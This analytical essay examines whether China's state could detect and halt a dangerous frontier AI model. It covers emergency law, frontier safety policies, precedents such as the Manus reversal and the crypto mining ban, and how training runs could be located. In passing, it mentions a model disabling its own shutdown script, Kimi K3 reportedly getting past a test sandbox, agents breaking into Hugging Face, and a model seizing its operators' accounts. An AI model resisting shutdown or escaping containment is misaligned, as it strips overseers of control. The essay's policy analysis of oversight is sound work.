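Later events fit her account fairly well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into a period of minimal regulation, a crackdown from 2020, a loosening from 2022 to revive growth, and an unsettled period after DeepSeek's breakthrough. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued final rules on AI companions that were softer overall than the draft but stricter about protecting children, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter.

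The account is less useful for prediction. Reviewing *High Wire* in the journal Pacific Affairs, Yukyung Yeo asks whether generative AI will go through the same cycle but leaves the question open, because nobody has identified the conditions that would trigger a crackdown. A tendency to overreact might even help if a crackdown on AI came before a dangerous model did.

### Three claims that people run together

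Critics of party control tend to make several claims at once:

- **The state would act too late.** The order to stop would come when the harm was under way or beyond repair.
- **The state would act badly.** The order might come in time, but officials would stop the wrong thing, overreach or destroy what they needed to know.
- **The party's involvement makes a crisis more likely.** Pressure to win and censorship of accidents would create dangers that would not otherwise exist.

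These claims don't depend on each other. A government could, for example, respond well to crises that it had provoked. Zhang's theory mainly supports the claim about lateness. She uses the 2020–2022 crackdown as evidence that the state can also act badly. In an AI equivalent, officials could respond to an incident at one lab by closing ten and detaining the only engineers who know where the copies of the model are. Drexel and Kelley make all three claims, and their points about ambition and disaster amnesia support the last one.

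The distinction matters because the five steps of a response begin only once there is something to notice. Lateness and bad handling lower the chance that the response succeeds. A higher chance of crisis enters separately:

P(disaster) = P(crisis) × (1 − P(success))

Suppose that, without the party's involvement, there would be a 10% chance of a crisis and a 20% chance of stopping it. The chance of disaster is then 8%. Now suppose party control doubles the chance of stopping a crisis to 40%, but also doubles the chance of having one to 20%. The chance of disaster rises to 12%. The state would have to stop 60% of crises to bring it back down to 8%. These figures are invented, but they show why the party's many powers over companies don't settle whether its control makes people safer.

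The claim about causing crises also has the weakest evidence. Drexel and Kelley mostly compare China with the United States, but the formula requires a comparison between Chinese labs under party control and the same labs without it. If the party took no interest in AI, Chinese companies would presumably still race each other, and the public would still be optimistic about the technology. The party is directly responsible for censoring accidents, however, so disaster amnesia is the essay's best reason to think that party control itself adds to the danger.

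### What the replies answer

One reply is that the essay is out of date, because Drexel and Kelley wrote it before AI entered the national emergency plan and before TC260 published its first safety framework. In October 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance that repeated Xi's 2025 call for monitoring and emergency systems, as China Money Network's *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports. This reply mainly answers the claim that the state would act too late. It perhaps also answers part of the claim that the state would act badly, since officials who have rehearsed their roles should improvise less. It does not answer the claim about causing crises. The same guidance promotes the wide use of AI in industry and faster breakthroughs in strategic technologies, the ambition that worried Drexel and Kelley. They would also object that having a plan does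 not ensure a good response. They note that China had spent $850 million after SARS on preventing another cover-up before Covid-19 began.

Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, a column for the state-run China Daily, gives a different answer to the charge that Chinese regulators act too late. Zhang argues that they are fast and step in when an application begins to cause "tangible social concerns". This approach is sensible for deepfakes or addictive apps, where early victims are few and the harm builds gradually, but for an engineered pathogen it would mean waiting for the outbreak.

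The safety record of some Chinese industries is a better reply to Drexel and Kelley's claim that the party makes accidents more likely. Official figures for coal mine deaths fell from about 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year around 2020, while output more than doubled. The government closed thousands of small mines and tied officials' careers to the death toll. That gave officials a reason to hide deaths as well as prevent them, but concealment is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Chinese airlines went from August 2010 to March 2022 without a fatal airliner crash. Engineers and officials also evidently remembered the Wenzhou train collision, one of Drexel and Kelley's own examples, even if the public forgot it. The government slowed the trains and suspended approvals for new lines afterward, and there has been no comparable collision since on a high-speed network that is now several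 times longer.

So a censored country can learn from accidents if its leaders care about them. But learning took years, and it relied on accidents that were frequent, easy to count and small enough to survive. Coal mining, for example, killed thousands of people a year. Frontier AI may not cause a series of moderate accidents before a very large one, so we can infer little from these successes about whether the state would act in time without earlier accidents to learn from.

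Others reply that democracies mishandle disasters too. In 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England, and the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full report from the public. Drexel and Kelley themselves concede that the United States "confronts a high risk of costly failures" in AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, a US company. This reply weakens all three claims as comparisons, because democratic governments can also be late, clumsy or reckless, but it is not evidence that Beijing would handle a crisis well.

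The 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant may count against relying on any government alone. Engineers at the company that ran the plant estimated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 meters could strike it. The company did not build defenses against a wave that high, and it gave the regulator the estimate only in March 2011, four days before the tsunami hit.

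## The case that state power needs company safety work

A regulator, however powerful, cannot act on a tsunami estimate that the plant's owner has kept to itself, as happened at Fukushima. People who take a middle position on Chinese AI expect a similar problem. They accept that the party-state can stop a lab, but they argue that even competent, honest officials depend on developers to tell them when to act.

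Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed support for this position, although they don't describe it in these terms. They ask how China could prepare for catastrophes caused by AI, and most of the preparation they recommend would take place inside AI companies.

### China's emergency system

China has one general law for emergencies, from floods to riots. NPC Observer's *Post-Covid Revisions to China's Emergency Response and Border Health Laws* (2024) traces its latest revision to an April 2020 legislative plan to fix weaknesses that Covid-19 had exposed. The revised Emergency Response Law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), took effect in November 2024. It defines an emergency as an event that happens suddenly, causes or could cause serious harm to society, and requires emergency measures. Officials can therefore act before anyone is hurt, but a slow loss of control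 over AI would not fit the definition well because it would not be sudden.

The drafters do not seem to have had dangerous AI in mind, since they mention AI only once, in a list of technologies that emergency responders should use more. Even so, several general duties would apply to an AI lab. Every organization in China must regularly assess its own hazards, remove them, and report possible emergencies to the authorities. Anyone who notices signs of an emergency must report them immediately, and nobody may delay or falsify a report or obstruct someone else's. After an accident, the organization responsible for the site must start controlling the source of the danger while it notifies officials. Mines, chemical plants and companies that handle radioactive material must also write specific emergency plans, but AI labs are not on that list.

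The government of the county or city district where an emergency begins has to contain it and report upward, skipping a level if necessary, unless another law puts a central ministry in charge. The State Council directs the response to the most serious emergencies. A district government is unlikely to employ anyone who can interpret a dangerous-capability evaluation, so it would probably rely on the lab's own account in the first hours.

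Zhang and colleagues note that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", and they take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. But the plan's section on types of emergency, as printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), has no entry for AI. It does include incidents involving cybersecurity, network data and information security, which it classes as accidents, along with mining disasters and oil spills. So the leadership wants people to watch for AI incidents, but officials would probably have to handle one as a cyber or data incident, at least at first.

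In April 2025, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. In the same speech, he told officials to face up to China's weaknesses in AI and concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, according to a Xinhua report that Shaanxi Normal University Affiliated High School (2025) reprinted. Soon afterwards, in a white paper on national security, the State Council promised quick, graded responses to emerging technologies such as AI.

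Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025) summarizes the emergency-response guide that TC260 adopted in September 2025 for AI service providers and the government departments that respond to incidents. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide's ten categories of incident include content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. TC260 took these categories from a 2023 national standard for cybersecurity incidents in general. A lab whose model resisted its operators would have to classify the incident under categories that were not designed for it.

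The guide's four severity levels depend on how important the affected service and data are, how much business the company loses, and how much harm society suffers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that the guide puts, for example, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security at Level 1, the most serious, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data at Level 2. Providers must report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately, while Level 4 incidents require only routine reporting.

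This scale works well enough for a leak but less well for a warning sign. If a model disabled its own shutdown script during an internal test, the company would lose no business and nobody would be harmed, so the episode could be rated Level 4 or fall outside the scale. The guide also may not apply, because it covers AI services and a model that only the company's engineers use may not count as one.

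Taken together, the law and the guide divide the work roughly as follows (TC260 calls the last phase "review and improvement"):

| Phase | What officials do | What the AI company does |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Survey and register hazards, write emergency plans, train staff | Assesses its own hazards, sets up a response team, writes plans, holds drills |
| Monitoring and early warning | Run monitoring networks, pool reports, consult experts, issue alerts | Monitors its service, sets automatic alerts, reports signs of danger |
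| Response and rescue | Take command, close sites, suspend operations, demand information | Controls the source of the danger, investigates, repairs and retests the service |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate the causes and report the lessons to the next level up | Reviews its response and updates its plans |

Officials have duties in every phase, but their monitoring networks were built for dangers they can observe from outside, such as rising rivers and disease outbreaks. With AI, they mostly rely on the company to report problems. Future of Life Institute lists a similar arrangement in the CAC's 2023 Interim Measures, which require a provider that detects illegal content or misuse to stop it promptly, fix the problem and inform the authorities. This requirement doesn't cover problems the provider fails to detect.

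### Where frontier safety policies fit

Zhang and colleagues propose to fill this gap with frontier safety policies. Such a policy sets thresholds, ties precautions to them, commits the company to test whether a model has reached one, and includes emergency plans. The policy analyst Holden Karnofsky calls the basic form an "if-then commitment", which people can sign even if they disagree about whether a dangerous ability is two years away or twenty.

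In China's system, the thresholds and protections belong to the first phase, prevention and preparedness. A company might decide in advance not to release any model that helps novices grow a pathogen until outside experts have tried and failed to break its safeguards. The tests belong to the second phase, monitoring and early warning. They include questions about dangerous knowledge, long tasks the model carries out as an agent, and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much more people can do with the model than with the tools they already have.

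Zhang and colleagues compare this testing to the work of the China Earthquake Administration, a state agency that monitors seismic activity to give people early warning. In their comparison, the developer takes the agency's place. The agency's seismographs can detect a tremor without anyone's cooperation, but officials would have no similar way to learn what an unreleased model can do while only its developer can run it.

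Company safety work could complement state power at several steps of a response, not only the first. If the company and its regulator had already agreed on a written policy for what to do at each threshold, they would not have to negotiate it during the crisis, which could save days in deciding to stop. The company's test records would also help investigators work out afterward when a dangerous ability first appeared.

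Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policies contribute much less to the last two phases, response and recovery. For response, they suggest that a company should be ready to cut off its own staff's access to a dangerous model as well as the public's, and that firms that rent out computing power should deny a runaway model the hardware it needs to spread. For recovery, they recommend "blameless" reviews, which look for causes without punishing anyone, because people then speak more honestly. Such reviews would fit awkwardly with the Emergency Response Law, which provides for discipline against officials at fault, and for closures and fines of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) against organizations.

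The main proposal is to make frontier safety policies a condition of doing business. Before a company offers a model to the public, it already has to submit documents about its training data and monitoring plans, and show through tests that the model does not pose any of the 31 risks in the April 2025 standard. Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy to the documents and catastrophic risks to the tests. The policy would have to name several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities. Regulators might also require companies to run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk tests and report the results. There is some precedent, since a February 2024 draft of the standard told providers to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons.

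State power is important in this plan because it would make companies do safety work they might otherwise skip. But registration would still come late for a model the company was already using internally.

### Safety work that Chinese institutions already give to developers

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that shows how such a policy would work in practice. One of its red lines in biology is a model that lowers the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The tests for this red line include WMDP-Bio, which measures hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which measures practical research skills.

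The yellow line comes earlier, to give developers time to act while the model is still too weak to cause a catastrophe. A developer that tests only just before launch may find that the model has already passed both lines, and must then deal urgently with a problem it could have handled gradually. The framework therefore asks developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and to keep assessing it after release. Officials could learn a great deal from these results, but only after the developer has produced them.

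The framework is voluntary. Regulators went further in May 2026, when the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper agent behavior, The Straits Times reports. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned training data and manipulated algorithms. Users are supposed to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

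Regulators made developers responsible for blocking as well as discovery. The state has police and controls electricity and networks, but an agent can take thousands of actions before an official has finished reading the first report. The company that runs the agent can revoke its permissions in seconds. In a fast crisis, the developer may be the only one able to stop the agent, whoever gives the order.

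Regulators also rely on companies for knowledge. The Carnegie Endowment notes that experts from companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to TC260's safety framework.

The framework and the guidelines show that China's current arrangements would work badly with companies that had no safety staff. But this doesn't prove that the state must rely on developers. Officials may have given them the work because companies can pay for it and take the blame if it fails. Chinese mining companies also have to check their own shafts for gas, and the state still sends inspectors.

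### An illustrative calculation

The earlier invented example gave every step after noticing the same chance of success. The middle position implies better odds for enforcement than for reporting or deciding, as in the following numbers, which are also invented. Suppose the chance of noticing a dangerous model in time is 0.3. Given each step before, the chance that the warning reaches people with the power to act is 0.7, the chance that they decide to stop the model is 0.7, and the chance that the stop works in time, including the final check, is 0.95. The chance that the whole response succeeds is then

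0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 ≈ 0.14

Perfect enforcement would raise the response's chance of success only to about 0.15. Doubling the chance of noticing, to 0.6, would raise it to about 0.28. If the chance of noticing stayed at 0.3, the response could never succeed more than 30% of the time, however well everyone else performed.

Reporting warnings and acting on them also matter in this example. If every warning reached the leaders and they always acted on it, the chance of a successful response would also be about 0.28, with no improvement in detection. Less reporting could also cancel out the benefit of better detection. A company could double its testing, but its managers, afraid of what officials would do with the results, could become half as likely to report them. The chance of noticing a problem would then rise to 0.6, the chance of reporting it would fall to 0.35, and the response would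 be no more likely to succeed than before. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers tries to reduce this fear with the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The conclusion depends heavily on the values 0.3 and 0.95. If the two numbers were swapped, the total would be the same, but strengthening the state's enforcement would be the best way to raise it. So the middle position needs evidence that enforcement is strong and detection is weak.

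### When state power would still be a substitute

State power could still replace company safety work, but only if the state could raise the chance of noticing by its own means. Suppose the 0.3 depends mostly on companies' safety staff. If it fell to 0.05 without them, the whole response would succeed about 2% of the time. The state would then have to bring the chance of noticing back to 0.3 through its own testing, inspectors or informants.

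The state might not have to notice quite that many dangerous models, because a government evaluator who finds a problem does not have to persuade a company to report it. If that raised the chance of a warning reaching the leaders from 0.7 to 0.9, the state would need to notice only about 23% of dangerous models to match the original result. People who emphasize the knowledge inside companies tend to overlook this advantage of state testing.

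Chinese officials have noticed at least one AI danger without waiting for the developer. In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. According to Zhang and colleagues, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database in February that the agent might carry out unauthorized operations. In March, the national computer emergency response center warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators moved quickly to restrict its use in government agencies and state-owned companies.

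Outside testers have found dangers in Chinese models too. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox, or sealed test environment, at the British government's AI Security Institute. That same month, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its public monitoring platform had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. If a foreign government and a Beijing consultancy can find such dangers, the Chinese state presumably could as well.

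But outsiders already had access to OpenClaw and to these models. Problems are harder to catch in a model that has never left the lab. The most direct way for the state to catch them would be to put its own monitors inside the companies. Anthropic has advocated for independent monitors, but China has not proposed placing monitors inside companies, according to The Straits Times. China's standards allow developers to commission outside assessments but leave that choice to the developer. There is some official interest in doing more. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority also stressed the need for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, as AI Safety in China reports. It is also unclear whether state evaluators could find a well-hidden danger, even with full access.

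### Would company policies mean anything?

Even if all this is true, frontier safety policies might not help, because a company can write an impressive policy and ignore it. The record so far gives good reason to doubt them. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, twenty companies promised to set risk thresholds and publish safety frameworks. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were among them, and none had published a framework by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. Western companies have broken promises as well, and eight of the twenty signatories had failed to keep this one.

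A company that publishes a safety policy may also abandon parts of it later. In February 2026, Anthropic, which wrote the first policy of this kind, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one company's pause does little for safety if its rivals continue. Chinese companies face the same problem, with rivals at home and in the United States. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that it is unclear how far Chinese companies rushing to develop new models will follow even existing written standards.

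Zhang and colleagues largely accept the objection to voluntary policies. They propose making the policies binding, and they treat Anthropic's retreat as an argument for doing so. If a company needed a policy and passing test results to register a model, it would lose its market by ignoring them. This argument is stronger in China than it would be in most countries, because Chinese companies already do a great deal of tedious work to satisfy the rules on political content, without which they cannot launch. A binding rule would also ease the collective action problem among Chinese companies, since all of them would have to stop at the same threshold, though it would not bind their American rivals.

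It would not guarantee good tests. Zhang and colleagues concede that the policies depend on the quality of the evaluations and thresholds in them, and that nobody can write a threshold for a danger nobody has thought of. They also concede that companies may underreport and that government requirements may be too rigid. They cite Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance and warns that the high cost of a pause gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Schuett recommends internal auditors, and other researchers propose outside reviews of whether a company has kept to its policy.

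Such reviews would catch a company that skipped its tests, but a company that ran weak tests would be harder to catch. An official can check a chatbot's political reliability by typing in a few forbidden questions, so a company gains little by faking that test. But the official would need some of the testers' skills to judge whether a biology evaluation was too easy, or whether engineers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

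## Can the Chinese state stop an AI company in time?

An official who reads an evaluation correctly still has to be able to stop the model. There is no public record of a Chinese agency stopping a training run or removing a model from a company's internal systems. The party-state has closed a great deal before, but most of it was services, deals or plans to build something, and stopping a model is a different job. Because of those closures, most people in this debate assume that a stop would have something like the 95% chance of working in time used in the previous section's invented example.

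### What the law lets officials do

Regulators' most obvious power is to suspend a company's public AI service, but this is a weak way to stop the company. Under Article 21 of the 2023 Interim Measures, regulators can order an AI provider to correct a problem by a deadline, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspectors, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical help. But Article 2, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), exempts models that are not open to the public, so a lab could obey a suspension order by taking its chatbot offline and keep training its next model.

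Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, as passed in 2016, lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during an emergency. Before the law existed, officials cut off most of Xinjiang's internet access for about ten months after deadly riots in Urumqi in July 2009. Isolating a data center would keep a model from copying itself elsewhere and would cut off agents elsewhere that depend on the model. It would not stop a training run, because the chips exchange data over cables inside the building.

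The Emergency Response Law fits a training run better. Article 73 allows the government in charge of an emergency to seal off dangerous sites, restrict the use of equipment, and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. These powers apply whether or not the public can use the model. Under Article 12, officials can also requisition equipment and premises, but must return them and compensate for any loss. Taking over a data center would give officials the machines, but not necessarily the passwords or anyone who knows which of several thousand jobs to stop.

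Cutting the electricity would face legal and practical obstacles, and the practical ones are bigger. Article 74 lets officials control the power supply to an area during "social security incidents" such as riots, but the national emergency plan classes cyber incidents as accidents. This would probably not delay officials for long, since state-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid. However, large data centers have batteries and diesel generators, often with enough fuel for half a day or more, so officials would still need someone inside to cooperate. A power cut also leaves the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, on disk, and anyone with that file and enough chips can resume the run.

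Officials can also coerce individuals. Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law allows central government departments to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if they think the departure may harm national security or interests. Under Article 75 of the Criminal Procedure Law, police can hold national security suspects for up to six months at a place the police choose, outside the ordinary detention system. Officials can use these powers quickly, and as easily against people working on internal projects as on public ones. An engineer threatened with detention will probably agree to stop a run, but this works only if the engineer is in China and has the access needed to stop it.

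The government can also block or reverse a foreign investment, and in October 2026 it began to require registration before companies transfer certain AI technologies abroad. Neither power affects what a Chinese company trains at home.

A Chinese executive would probably obey without studying these articles first. Regulators often summon companies for "talks" without starting a legal procedure, and few companies would answer that Article 2 exempts them. The gaps in the law matter mainly because they leave nobody responsible. No published rule names the agency that would halt a training run, the person it should call at the lab, or what the lab must have ready. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) describes plans, without a timetable, for standards that might fill some of these gaps.

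### The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

The best-documented use of state power against a leading Chinese AI company is an order to undo the sale of Manus, which makes AI agents. Its founders started the company in Wuhan and Beijing and launched their agent in March 2025. They moved the headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, then sold the company to Meta in December for about $2 billion.

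On January 8, 2026, the commerce ministry announced that it would assess the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) summoned two of the founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reports that they could still travel within the country.

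On April 27, the NDRC office that runs foreign investment security reviews ordered Meta's acquisition of Manus reversed, in a single sentence with no explanation. It acted under measures in force since 2021. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* calls this a weapon Beijing had never publicly used before. O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a law firm's memo to clients, explains why officials chose it. They had also considered the rules on technology exports and data transfers, but neither allowed them to reverse a change of ownership. An antitrust case would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published, reasoned decision, while a security review required neither.

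Chinese officials did not have to review Meta's deal with Manus quickly. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) sets out three review stages of 15, 30 and 60 business days, or about five months in total, which officials can extend in special circumstances. If they prohibit a deal that has already closed, they can make the parties sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

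Restoring it was awkward because, as Fortune (2026) pointed out the day after the order, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and investors had received their money. The Decoder reports that Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems. Around the start of June, five weeks after the order, Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026).

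Reversing the change of ownership took longer. In August a group that included Tencent and two other former investors bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark, the American firm that had been the largest shareholder before the sale, did not take part. At about the same time, 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* relayed a Financial Times report that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban. Manus formally became independent again on September 1, 127 days after the order and almost eight months after the commerce ministry's announcement, according to 财新's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

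This was an impressive display of reach. Beijing undid a completed purchase by Meta, one of the world's richest companies, of a startup that had left China specifically to escape its control. Meta did not contest the decision, perhaps partly because Chinese advertisers bring it billions of dollars a year. The founders' presence in Beijing must have helped too, and people who expect to build something dangerous might be more careful about accepting an invitation to go there.

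The case is much weaker evidence about an AI crisis, because the order stopped a transaction and left the technology alone. Manus's agent kept working for customers while lawyers and investors rearranged the ownership. The main disruption for users came in late August, when the company deleted some of the data they had created since December 29. *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that they had 12 days to download it. To enforce the order, officials did not need to find a training run or work out what a model was doing. It is also unclear how anyone in Beijing could check that servers in the United States no longer held Manus's technology, and that check would matter most if the technology were dangerous.

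### Three years of sudden stops, and one earlier freeze

The state halted Ant Group's stock market listing much faster. Jack Ma attacked the regulators in a speech on October 24, 2020. On November 2, four agencies summoned him and two of Ant's executives, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, which would have raised at least $34 billion. Ant's payment app, which hundreds of millions of people used, never closed. The restructuring that followed lasted until July 2023, when regulators fined the company about 7.1 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) and signaled that the matter was over.

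The wider crackdown fits Angela Huyue Zhang's account of abrupt swings in regulation. During it, the CAC moved even faster against the ride-hailing company Didi. Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on June 30, 2021. Two days later, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped new users from registering, and on July 4 it ordered app stores to remove the app. People who already had the app could still call a car. Registration resumed only in January 2023, after a fine of about $1.2 billion. Also in July 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, and New Oriental, one of the biggest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people that year.

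So officials can act within days and will accept very large losses, as they did in 2021, which means a frontier lab's market value is unlikely to protect it. But with Ant and Didi, officials controlled something the company needed from outside, such as an exchange's permission to list or a place in an app store. A lab that already has its chips and data needs very little from outside to finish a training run.

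The 2011 freeze on new nuclear plants is perhaps the most encouraging precedent, because China acted after an accident in another country. On March 16, five days after the tsunami hit Fukushima, the State Council suspended approvals for new plants, including projects already in preparation, and ordered safety inspections of existing plants. China was then building more reactors than any other country. The freeze lasted until October 2012, when the government resumed approvals with stricter safety standards and ruled out inland plants for the time being.

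This case is reasonable evidence that the party would stop dangerous AI, since leaders paused a strategic industry for 19 months in response to a foreign company's disaster. But China's 13 or so working reactors kept running, and work continued on most of those under construction. The government stopped projects that had not yet begun, which was easy because no one can build a reactor in China without its approval. Labs need no comparable approval to start a training run. If the government introduced such a requirement, a freeze on AI could work in much the same way, at least for new models.

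### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

The closest parallel to halting AI training is China's 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running large numbers of specialized computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. Like AI training, mining takes buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity, and officials had to stop it when it was already under way in many places.

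On May 21, 2021, a State Council committee under Vice Premier Liu He promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining. Provinces with cheap power followed with their own orders. On June 18, Sichuan told its power companies to find mines and cut off their electricity, with a deadline of June 20 for 26 suspected projects. In September, central agencies banned new mining projects nationwide and told local governments to phase out the rest.

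The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, tracks each country's share of the computing power that goes into Bitcoin. Its figures for China were:

| Month | China's share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| July and August 2021 | effectively zero |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

The September figure casts doubt on the apparently complete success up to August. Miners could hardly have brought more than a fifth of the world's capacity back to China in a month, so mining there had probably never fallen to zero. The Centre bases its figures on the internet addresses of miners in a few large pools, a sample of roughly a third of the total. It concluded that many Chinese miners had probably kept running in the summer behind foreign proxy servers. By autumn, some apparently felt safe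 enough to stop hiding. In late 2025, Reuters reported another revival, citing an industry estimate that China had about 14% of world mining.

Local officials sometimes helped hide the mining. In August 2023, a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao Yi, a former party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Xiao had given a mining company subsidies and guaranteed electricity, and had its power consumption disguised in official statistics. At one point the company used about a tenth of the city's electricity. An AI lab that brings a city prestige and tax revenue would have similar support from local officials.

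The mining ban worked fairly well for the government's purposes. The government wanted to reduce electricity waste and financial speculation, and getting rid of most mining achieved most of that, even if a fifth of the activity kept running. A crackdown on a dangerous AI model that left as much running would quite possibly fail, because one surviving copy may do nearly as much harm as ten.

### Where AI training is easier to find, and where it is harder

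A frontier training run is nevertheless a bigger and less movable target than a bitcoin mine. China's draft export rules of October 2026 give a convenient size for one. Among other tests, they cover large-model technology that takes at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, as Mercer (2026), in *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, reports. Suppose a good chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and the developer wants to finish in 90 days. The number of chips is then

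10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts. A grid operator could not overlook that. Less efficient Chinese chips would need more.

Miners can also spread out their machines, because each one works on the puzzle alone. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so developers normally keep them in one building or in a few sites with very fast links. Researchers have been finding ways to train across more distant sites, but these methods are somewhat slower and still awkward for building a frontier model. Officials know where to find the offices of the few Chinese companies that could attempt to build one.

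Cryptocurrency mining was illegal after 2021, so an unexplained electricity load was a reason to send the police. But AI data centers are legal, and the government encourages companies to build them. An inspector would struggle to tell a dangerous training run from a customer service chatbot by the electricity meter alone. Many training runs also take place in cloud data centers that serve hospitals, banks and other companies, so cutting the power would disrupt them as well as the lab. To stop only the dangerous run, officials need the company or the cloud provider to identify it.

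A model also becomes much harder to find and stop once training ends. A model with 2 trillion parameters, another threshold in the draft rules, takes up about 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Two or three servers can run it on perhaps 30 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power it took to train. Internal use on that scale would not stand out from the ordinary activity of any technology company. The state therefore has its best chance of stopping a model during training, which is also when outsiders have the least reason to suspect anything.

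### Copies that no order can reach

If the developer has published a model's weights, the state cannot stop the model in the ordinary sense. In 2023, Meta meant to share its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but about a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on a public forum as a file-sharing link. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. A Chinese order could remove a model from Chinese websites and forbid Chinese companies to run it. China's censorship might make this more effective than Meta's requests were, but the order would not affect copies on computers in other countries.

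Published weights also have benefits. The Straits Times reports that after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company analyzed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, because more restricted American models were less useful for the work. A government that could recall every copy would sometimes take away a defender's best tool during an attack.

Officials' last chance to control the weights is therefore just before release, and their new export rules make little use of it. In an October 2026 notice, the commerce ministry proposes to control 23 AI technologies but leaves out anything already public through open-source release or academic papers (商务部, 2026). For future open-source releases, the ministry plans automatic licenses, which it says should let companies export almost as soon as they apply, according to Xinhua. The ministry gives keeping AI under human control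 as one aim of the rules. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, but a general model that turned out to be dangerous in some other way might well be licensed automatically. Even an automatic license would give officials some notice of a release, and in a crisis they could presumably stop issuing such licenses.

The same notice partly closes the gap that Manus exposed. Since October 16, anyone with a covered technology has had to register before a foreign buyer takes ownership or control of it, including in deals already under way. The ministry should therefore learn of a sale like Manus's before it happens. This helps keep technology in China but doesn't ensure that it stays under control.

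Chinese labs also use computers abroad, partly to get Nvidia chips they can't buy at home. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers. Mercer, citing Reuters, notes that researchers at major Chinese labs have been asking whether the new rules cover training on foreign-owned servers. Beijing can't cut the power to a data center in Malaysia, but it can order the lab's managers in China to end the run, and they probably would, since they and their families live there. That works as long as the managers still control the run. If a model had taken over its operators' accounts, or a thief had copied it, Beijing would have to ask another government for help.

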